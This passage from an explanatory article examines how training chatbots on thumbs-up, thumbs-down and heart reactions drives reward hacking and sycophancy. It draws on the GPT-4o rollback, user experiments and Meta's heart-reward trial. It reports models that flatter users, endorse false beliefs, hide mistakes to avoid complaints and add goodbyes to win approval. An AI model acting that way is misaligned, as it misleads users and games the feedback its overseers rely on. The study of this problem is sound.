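The effect of heavy training is harder to predict, because exp(*R*/*β*) gives enormous weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even if agreeing responses score worse on average than corrections, so a developer who compares only average rewards would miss the increase.

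They also trace the reward gap to the raters' preferences. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, they calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average over all pairs. If the reward model's assumption about preferences is correct, agreement earns a higher average reward exactly when this number is positive. The number can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs, since a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

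These results assume unlimited rating data, a reward model that can represent any pattern of preferences, and training that reaches the exact optimum, none of which holds in practice. The analysis also assumes that raters compare two responses, so the part that links their ratings to the reward would need a new proof for thumbs clicks. The first theorem would still apply, because it holds for any fixed reward, including a classifier's prediction of clicks.

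To test the theory, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Correcting the user earned the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing did on roughly 30% to 40% of them. Selecting more strongly for reward made agreement more common on the prompts where it earned more and less common on the others, as predicted.

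The bias could be worse with thumbs clicks, because users rate answers to their own questions. A user who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that confirms it because they think it's true, whereas an independent rater might know it's false. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from the person who wrote the prompt makes models more sycophantic for this reason, but they don't test this.

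### Picking the best of several responses

A developer can also use a reward without changing the model. In best-of-*N* sampling, the model writes *N* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

If a trait appears in a share *p* of responses and a response with it always outscores one without it, the user sees the trait unless all *N* responses lack it. The probability of that is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the trait appears with probability

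1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For a trait the model shows 5% of the time, this gives 19% with 4 responses, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. For traits that don't always win, Shapira and colleagues show that the increase is *N* times the covariance between the trait and *U*^(*N* − 1), where *U* is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than the given one. As *N* grows, the increase depends more on the very highest-scoring responses, so a trait that rarely raises a response's score can still spread if those responses tend to have it.

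Developers can also train the model on the winning responses and repeat the process. At Meta, Han and colleagues picked the best of four responses in each round. The effect compounds. If 5% of responses have a trait that always wins, and the model learns to imitate the winners perfectly, the share rises to 19% after one round, 56% after two and 96% after three. In this case, three rounds of best-of-4 have the same effect as one round of best-of-64. Real training is slower, since models imitate imperfectly and Meta penalised drift.

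### When more training makes things worse

Besides making a bad trait more common, enough training can lower the overall quality of the responses even while the reward keeps rising. The classic measurements of this over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and use models of the GPT-3 generation. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

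The gold score first rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL, and *a* and *b* for constants that depend on the proxy, these curves fitted the data:

best-of-*N*: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* × log *d*)

In both formulas, *a* reflects how much the proxy helps at first and *b* how quickly it stops helping. The best-of-*N* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and at twice that distance the optimised model is no better than the original. The researchers chose the best-of-*N* formula using values of *N* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data generally raised the peak. A KL penalty didn't raise it and in these experiments acted like stopping the training early, although the researchers warn that this might depend on their settings.

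The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so all the damage came from the proxy's mistakes in learning them. With real users, the labels can be wrong too, and the paper says its experiments don't capture this error. If a developer treated actual clicks as the gold score, the curve would show when a model stops pleasing users, but the model might have stopped being accurate long before that.

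Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from methods like DPO that have no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for response length didn't prevent quality from declining.

The older experiments left open exactly how the peak depends on the amount of rating data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fill this gap. In their mathematical model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly with

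√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons that raters have made and *K* is the permitted KL. The smaller of the two sets the limit. If *K* is well below log *M*, the developer leaves improvements unused, and if it is well above, the policy risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, which is 500 times as many, raises √log *M* by only 40%.

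The researchers tested the prediction about *M* with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak scores. For the smallest proxy, plain log *M* fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish quickly. The pattern also held when they randomly changed a third of the labels.

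This is encouraging about accidental clicks, but the noise was random, and more data wouldn't correct a systematic failure to report hidden mistakes. Aouad and colleagues also used no human ratings, and instead of training a new model, they selected among responses that a fixed model had already written.

The decline can begin early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning on a reward computed automatically, without clicks. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test cases fell from 50% to 33%. That is a difference of only 14 cases, but a larger comparison after training leaves little doubt that accuracy fell. Of 320 cases, the model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its responses had also become longer, with more citations and legal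 jargon.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The rise and fall of these curves has more than one cause. Each of the four variants in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy can affect thumbs-downs:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Thumbs-down example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so a top score is partly luck. | An operator tests 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest thumbs-downs. Part of its lead disappears after the release. |
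| Extremal | The proxy and the goal go together in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. | Among a model's usual answers, the accurate ones get fewer thumbs-downs. After heavy training, it gets the fewest of all for invented facts that no user can check. |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. | Failures annoy users, and annoyed users click. A model that apologises charmingly gets fewer clicks and makes the same mistakes. |
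| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal manipulates the proxy. | A product team whose bonus depends on the thumbs-down rate moves the button into a menu. |

The regressional variant alone can't explain a decline in true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considers a proxy that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. On average, the share of an apparent improvement that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. If the two variances are equal, half of the improvement is real, however hard the developer selects for a high proxy score. True quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. The paper attributes the actual fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal variant.

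Users misjudge hidden mistakes much more often than obvious ones, so the error in their thumbs clicks is unlikely to be independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally defines the strength of the Goodhart effect without assuming independence, so its definitions suit user feedback better than earlier models do.

### When a flawed rating still helps

The covariance formula also applies to good traits. If *T* stands for being correct, light training makes correct answers more common whenever they earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Thumbs-down feedback often meets this condition, because even inattentive users complain more about bad answers than good ones. It doesn't when users dislike the right response, such as a justified refusal or an unwelcome fact.

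Whether training on thumbs-downs helps also depends on what the model can do. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 0.2% of correct answers, 2.5% of hidden mistakes and 5% of obvious mistakes. The reward is the log-odds that a response avoids a thumbs-down, and *β* is 0.25. On one kind of task, the model is often right, but the classifier can't tell its correct answers from its hidden mistakes, so both get the same reward. The other kind is too hard for the model, so every answer is wrong.

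| Invented example | Manageable task, before | After | Impossible task, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden mistakes | 10% | 14% | 20% | 82% |
| Obvious mistakes | 30% | almost 0% | 80% | 18% |
| Thumbs-down rate | 1.9% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

On the manageable task, training removes the obvious mistakes, and the share of wrong answers falls from 40% to 14%. The improvement is somewhat smaller than the clicks suggest, but users are much better off. Nearly all the remaining mistakes are hidden, and more training wouldn't remove them because they earn the same reward as correct answers.

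On the impossible task, training can't make the answers correct, so it makes the mistakes harder to see. Hidden mistakes draw half as many thumbs-downs as obvious ones, and training on that difference raises the odds of a hidden mistake about 18-fold. Every answer is still wrong, but the thumbs-down rate falls by a third because users are less likely to notice the mistakes.

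## Agreeing with users to win approval

Users find it especially hard to notice that an answer is wrong when it confirms what they already believe, because they have no reason to check it. They can also mistake a correct answer for a wrong one when it contradicts them. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can therefore lower the thumbs-down rate both by reducing how many failures users report and by sparing them corrections that they would have complained about.

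Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users ask questions based on a mistaken belief, and that 3% of the users the system corrects press thumbs-down, compared with 0.5% of those it agrees with. If training raises the system's rate of agreement from 50% to 88%, its wrong answers rise from 500 to 880, while its thumbs-downs fall from about 18 to about 8.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. This time, the changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data, and they included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and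 thumbs-down clicks.

The new model did well in most of OpenAI's tests. Its answers to fixed sets of test prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure success partly by thumbs clicks, the same kind of signal the company had used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably pass such a test.

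OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the launch process included no specific test for it. The experts who try out each new model by hand didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Some did report that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these vague doubts because its numbers were good and users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

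The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

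### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

Everything known about the changes, the tests and the launch decision comes from OpenAI. Outsiders can't verify it, but the company had little reason to invent a story that makes it look careless. Its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is much less certain.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The company's longer account of 2 May is more cautious, giving an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have played a part. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

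Changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.4 points below an honest one, while two new signals each score it 0.6 points above. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its own.) If the developer adds one new signal and gives it a quarter of the total weight, the flattering answer still scores 0.15 points lower. If the developer adds both, each with a quarter of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher. Tests of each change alone would show the honest answer still scoring higher, but a model trained with both changes would learn to flatter.

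OpenAI could have measured how much the thumbs reward contributed by training two versions that differed only in that reward and comparing how often they flattered users or endorsed their mistakes. Neither account reports such a test or gives thumbs-down rates for the old and new versions, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the rate fell. It's plausible that the thumbs reward made the model more sycophantic, but the published evidence doesn't prove it.

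Thumbs clicks may have influenced even the older version of GPT-4o. In its first statement, OpenAI described them as one of the signals it uses to teach its models how to behave, so it had probably used them in some form before April. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on them, but it said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

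### Experiments on whether people prefer agreement

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The experiments focused on personal conflicts because an AI system that takes the user's side in one can do harm, for instance by convincing people who behaved badly that they have nothing to apologise for.

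In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others judge who was in the wrong. The forum had blamed the person telling the story, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied how warm the answer sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed an AI or a human had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

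The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored on average, on scales from 1 to 7, when the answer took their side.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
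| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the answers that took their side roughly 9% to 15% better and trusted the source more. But these answers left them more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose answer had taken their side.

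The live chat is weaker evidence of a preference for sycophancy than it appears. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody had judged who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have disliked the critical version because it condemned them unfairly. The researchers didn't include a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval. The imagined disputes partly avoid the problem of unfair criticism, since the critical answers followed the forum's verdict, but there were only four disputes.

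None of the participants used a thumbs-down button either. The researchers asked everyone for a rating, whereas thumbs clicks come from the few users who feel strongly enough to give one. We can't tell from an average difference of half a point how many people would have clicked. Clicks would probably still favor agreement, since participants rated it higher in all three experiments.

Participants also often failed to recognise sycophancy, describing the sycophantic version as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Users who think they have received an honest assessment have no reason to press thumbs-down.

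### How much agreement people want

In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and then chose the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

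A thumbs click doesn't record whether the user found the answer useful or merely pleasant. The result also includes about 45% who preferred one of the less agreeable systems.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the default behaviour of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more and less sycophantic versions, changing only the system prompt. An "objective" version had to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. A mildly sycophantic version had to be supportive and gentle in its criticism, and a strongly sycophantic one had to agree even when this conflicted with the facts.

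The researchers first tested how easily a user could talk each version out of a correct answer. In a test based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer. Under this pressure, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

Next, 200 people talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. Another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as significantly less respectful and satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the default. But their ratings of the default and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly.

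These results suggest that users penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. Under pressure, the default version was about 22 percentage points less accurate than the objective version, yet users rated it higher. The strongly sycophantic version was another 51 points less accurate, and its ratings were not clearly better than the default's. A developer who trained on such ratings might therefore get a model that avoids disagreement but does not gush. However, each version had only about 50 users in each study, so the researchers could easily have missed a small preference for more flattery.

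They also found less harm than Cheng and colleagues did. The versions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails, which another language model graded. Both tasks were fairly forgiving, since the policy questions had no correct answer and all versions could still help with grammar and clarity.

### When flattery puts people off

People can recognise sycophancy when a researcher asks them about it directly. In an experiment from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than others, a very large difference for a psychology experiment.

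How sycophancy was related to trust depended on its form. Chatbots that seemed obsequious, or fawning, earned less trust (correlations of about −0.3), while those that seemed excited earned more (about 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust.

Users' annoyance may not be enough to keep sycophancy in check. Fawning may well draw thumbs-downs, so training on them could remove it. But this training would do little against uncritical agreement, a quieter form of sycophancy, if users neither trust a model less for it nor complain about it. This is only a prediction, because the experiment didn't train any models.

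### Thumbs ratings of real conversations

The most direct evidence on thumbs ratings comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed conversations with Claude that could leave users "disempowered". It looks for three risks: that users come to believe false things, let the AI make their moral judgements, or let it make personal decisions for them. Claude had, for example, told users that imagined persecution was real, declared people's partners to be "toxic", and written romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Where the risk was false beliefs, Claude most often sycophantically validated what users already thought, and rarely invented things outright.

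The researchers had a language model classify over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average for all rated conversations, and therefore a lower share of thumbs-downs. This pattern was consistent across subject areas. These shares are based only on rated conversations, while the thumbs-down rate an operator would normally report also includes unrated conversations in the total.

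The pattern changed when conversations contained signs that the risk had turned into harm:

| Conversations with signs that users had | Share of thumbs-ups compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Acted on the AI's personal decisions against their own values | Substantially lower |
| Adopted moral judgements that weren't their own | Substantially lower |

The researchers attribute the low ratings to regret. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote that "it wasn't me". People who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it, so they saw nothing to complain about. If this explanation is right, thumbs ratings capture only the harm that users recognise.

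The comparison uses different conversations rather than following the same users before and after they act. A user who regrets a message but never returns to the chat leaves the original thumbs-up in place. The data also can't show how the same users would have rated a better answer. The result for moral judgements may rest on few cases, because the researchers found no such harm in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. Severe risks were also rare in that sample, and the most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

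A reward model doesn't have to inherit users' bias. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each, and selected among them with a reward model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. The goals other than user approval may have offset most of the users' preference for these answers, but they didn't reliably favour better ones. The researchers are cautious about the exact size of the effect because the model that classified the answers was inconsistent.

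### Sycophancy without thumbs clicks

A developer who stopped training on thumbs clicks wouldn't get rid of sycophancy, because it has other causes. The simplest is the system prompt. On questions in which users state their opinion, Naveed and Fain's default version agreed with the user 71.7% of the time. The objective prompt lowered this to 54.8%, and the strongly sycophantic prompt raised it to 89.5%. All three versions used the same trained model, so an operator can make a system much more agreeable without new feedback or training.

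Cheng and colleagues also found sycophancy in models from seven developers. Across the 11 models they tested, the AI systems endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 posts where the Reddit forum had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The models included a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the April update. The study didn't examine how the developers had trained the models, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback.

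Paid raters are another possible source of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues show that comparisons between two answers can teach a reward model to favour agreement even if no user clicks a button. Most developers use other human ratings as well as thumbs clicks, so it is harder to attribute a model's sycophancy to the clicks. OpenAI, however, believes its primary signal was limiting sycophancy, which would make the added thumbs feedback a more likely cause.

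### OpenAI's measurements since the rollback

OpenAI published its first detailed sycophancy scores in August 2025, with the release of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), changing the system prompt had only a limited effect compared with further training, so the company trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. It took conversations resembling real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal.

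On a sycophancy test with a fixed set of prompts, where lower scores are better, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052, and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, GPT-5's standard model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

The A/B result is more convincing than the test on fixed prompts because it comes from a random sample of responses in real use. However, OpenAI called it preliminary and reported only the relative change, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy was before or after. OpenAI had also trained the model on a sycophancy score, and the system card doesn't explain how different that score was from the one used in the fixed-prompt test. If they were similar, part of the improvement could come from the model learning what earns a good score, as can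 happen with thumbs clicks. The card also gives no score for the withdrawn April update, so readers can't tell how much worse it was than the versions before and after.

OpenAI continued to learn from users' reactions. GPT-5 launched with a router, a system that picks the model for each request. OpenAI trains it continuously on signals including when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. A router that sends people to the more agreeable model could score well on the first two signals but badly on correctness.

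OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (October 2025) covers a related problem, how ChatGPT responds to users in emotional distress. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, and says the work reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. It also created new tests, including one for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. That test doesn't measure sycophancy, because a model can encourage people to depend on it without agreeing with everything they say.

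GPT-5.4-mini, a more recent OpenAI model, was still fairly easy to argue out of correct answers in Naveed and Fain's independent test, though it is a small model.

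## What happened when Meta trained on user reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to a reward based on heart reactions, then tested all three on real users. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update include no such comparison. A second Meta team, which builds the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, has explained why it decided not to train directly on predicted thumbs-ups. Neither team trained its model to avoid thumbs-downs, so both cases are about seeking approval.

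### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and add a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, they compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active one to two weeks later, controlling for other differences such as how many prompts they had sent.

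| First-day reaction | Odds ratio for staying, per 10-point increase in the reaction's share |
|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 |

An odds ratio of 1.08 means the odds of staying were 8% higher. Thumbs-downs predicted leaving about as strongly as hearts predicted staying, so these figures give little reason to prefer hearts. Han and colleagues also liked that hearts tended to follow encouraging, positive responses, so they were choosing a signal of tone from the start.

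The figures don't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, because someone who already likes the chatbot will probably both give hearts and come back. Even if hearts did make people stay, they are too rare to have much effect. The most heavily trained version raised the share of messages with a heart only from 0.1% to 0.128%. By the odds ratio above, that 0.028-point increase would improve the odds of staying by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the trained versions actually stayed longer.

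### One predictor, three weights

The classifier that predicts hearts is a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It reads the response, the latest prompt and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. On 5,000 conversations that took place after those in the training data, it ranked a response with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

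They also tested whether a reward model needs comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of such comparisons, randomly removed one answer from each pair, and trained a classifier on the single ratings that remained. It was only about 3% less accurate than a model trained on the full pairs. This is encouraging for anyone with thumbs data, but every remaining answer still had a correct label, so the test doesn't show what it means when users don't react.

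The chatbot had 70 billion parameters. Two other reward models, which had learned from trained annotators, scored helpfulness and safety with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Predicted hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Meta then ran an A/B test with about a million prompts per version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
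|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts per prompt | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% interval for that change | – | 0.7% to 18.7% | 18.7% to 37.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts went up, but Han and colleagues report that helpfulness scores fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because the scores come from a reward model that follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores counts. Adding 10 to every score would make both percentages tiny without changing the model's predictions. If the published scores are on the model's original scale, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the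 aggressive version means the model predicts that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. Nobody asked annotators to compare the versions.

A million prompts produced only about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,100 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The intervals in the table treat every prompt as independent. But Meta randomised users, not prompts, and a few enthusiastic users may give many of the hearts, so the true margins are probably wider. The moderate version's gain would no longer be statistically significant if the variance were just 17% larger than assumed. The aggressive version's gain would remain significant even if the variance were almost nine times as large.

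The test counted hearts per prompt, which creates another difficulty. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can improve its score in an A/B test by changing which prompts users send, even if it doesn't answer any given prompt better. Suppose that 1,000 conversations of five prompts each produce five hearts, a rate of 0.1%. If the chatbot ends each conversation one prompt earlier and still gets five hearts, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%. Han and colleagues don't report hearts per conversation, so it's unclear how much of their result came about this way. A chatbot can also lower its rate of thumbs-downs per prompt by prolonging conversations with easy small talk.

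### Goodbyes and missing questions

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Users were presumably reacting to the whole conversation, but the classifier learned to predict hearts from the goodbye.

The trained versions therefore tended to end conversations. When one user greeted the chatbot, a high-scoring response said it had been nice to chat and wished them a wonderful day. When another user repeatedly typed gibberish, the aggressive version answered with repeated goodbyes. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness score apparently didn't discourage such answers on the prompts where Meta rewarded hearts. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

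With four candidates per round, the best-of-*N* formula shows how fast such a habit can spread. If it appears in 0.72% of responses and always wins, its share among the selected responses is

1 − (1 − 0.0072)⁴ ≈ 2.85%

So even mild selection can make a rare habit four times as common. The result is close to the aggressive version's 2.8%, but it doesn't explain that figure. Meta repeated the selection over roughly 10,000 training steps, mixed several rewards and penalised drift. A response with a goodbye also isn't always the one picked. The moderate version was trained by picking the best of four too, and it ended up at 2.0%.

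Goodbyes can account for only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. If the additional goodbyes received hearts at twice the average rate, as in the training data, they would raise the total by about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone, which included more exclamation marks. The length of responses barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warm tone matters more than in maths problems.

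Both trained versions also ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. Losing some of these questions, such as routine offers of further help, matters little. But in one sample, a user said their day was going badly, and the baseline response ended with a question about what was on their mind. The response with the higher predicted score ended with reassurance and a list of resources instead.

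Han and colleagues saw reward hacking in the aggressive version but not in the moderate one, where they found no repetitive goodbyes. This seems too generous, because the moderate version said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and its follow-up questions had fallen as much as the aggressive version's. They say that trying several weights is an effective way to limit over-optimisation, but it only helps with habits that somebody notices.

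### Why a correlation of 0.95 isn't enough

Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts, alongside other checks, to decide which models to release. To test this, they had ten earlier models answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each model's average predicted hearts with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. However, Meta hadn't trained any of the ten specifically to earn hearts.

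A high correlation across the ten models can be misleading. Suppose ordinary messages get hearts 0.1% of the time and goodbyes 0.2%, but the classifier predicts 0.6% for goodbyes. If about 0.7% of messages are goodbyes in all ten models, the error adds roughly the same small amount to every score, and the correlation stays high. Now suppose a developer trains a model on the predictions until 30% of its messages are goodbyes. The predicted rate rises by about 140%, while the true rate rises by only 29%, because the new model writes many more of the messages that the unchanged classifier gets wrong.

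*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this problem. The proxy must correlate with the true goal under some starting policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then produces worse results on the true goal than that policy did. In one of the paper's traffic simulations, higher average speed went with shorter commutes as long as the cars drove roughly like humans. When the researchers trained some of the cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than before. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood sugar regulation, and in a language model trained on a learned reward.

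Measuring the correlation again after training might not reveal the problem. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that the proxy and the true reward were less correlated in trained models than in early ones, but the correlation was usually still high, even where reward hacking had occurred.

In Meta's case, the classifier predicted hearts fairly well. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, compared with actual increases in hearts of 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions were too high, but within the margins of error. With much heavier training, the gap might have widened. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a reward model's accuracy on the responses it learned from doesn't guarantee that the policy trained with it will behave well.

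The larger problem is that the 0.95 covers only how well predicted hearts matched actual hearts, not how well hearts tracked good answers. Hearts rose roughly as predicted while helpfulness fell, so even a perfect predictor of hearts wouldn't have prevented the drop in helpfulness.

### Four biases in thumbs-up data

Meta's character team tested classifiers that predicted two other signals: whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation. In a small study, both agreed well with the team's main reward models, trained on annotators' comparisons. The team still judged such classifiers unsuitable as direct rewards because it had found four biases.

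**Delayed feedback.** Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and click only when they get a concrete answer. The classifier therefore scores long answers higher than clarifying questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users give a thumbs-up to 2% of correct answers and 0.2% of clarifying questions. A chatbot that guesses what the user wants is right 60% of the time, so it gets a thumbs-up on 1.2% of its guesses. If it asks first, it is right 90% of the time, so it gets 0.2% for the question and 1.8% for the answer that follows. Asking is better over the whole conversation, with a total of 2% against 1.2%. But if the reward scores one response at a time, the question gets 0.2% and the guess gets 1.2%, so the chatbot learns to guess.

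Users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. This ending bias leads the classifier to favour flattery, which the team compares with the sycophancy of GPT-4o. Han and colleagues found a similar problem with heart reactions in a different product.

The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can therefore predict ratings fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without learning what makes a response good.

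The classifier's score depends too much on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns and too little on the latest response. A poor answer may still get a high score if the user has been enjoying the conversation.

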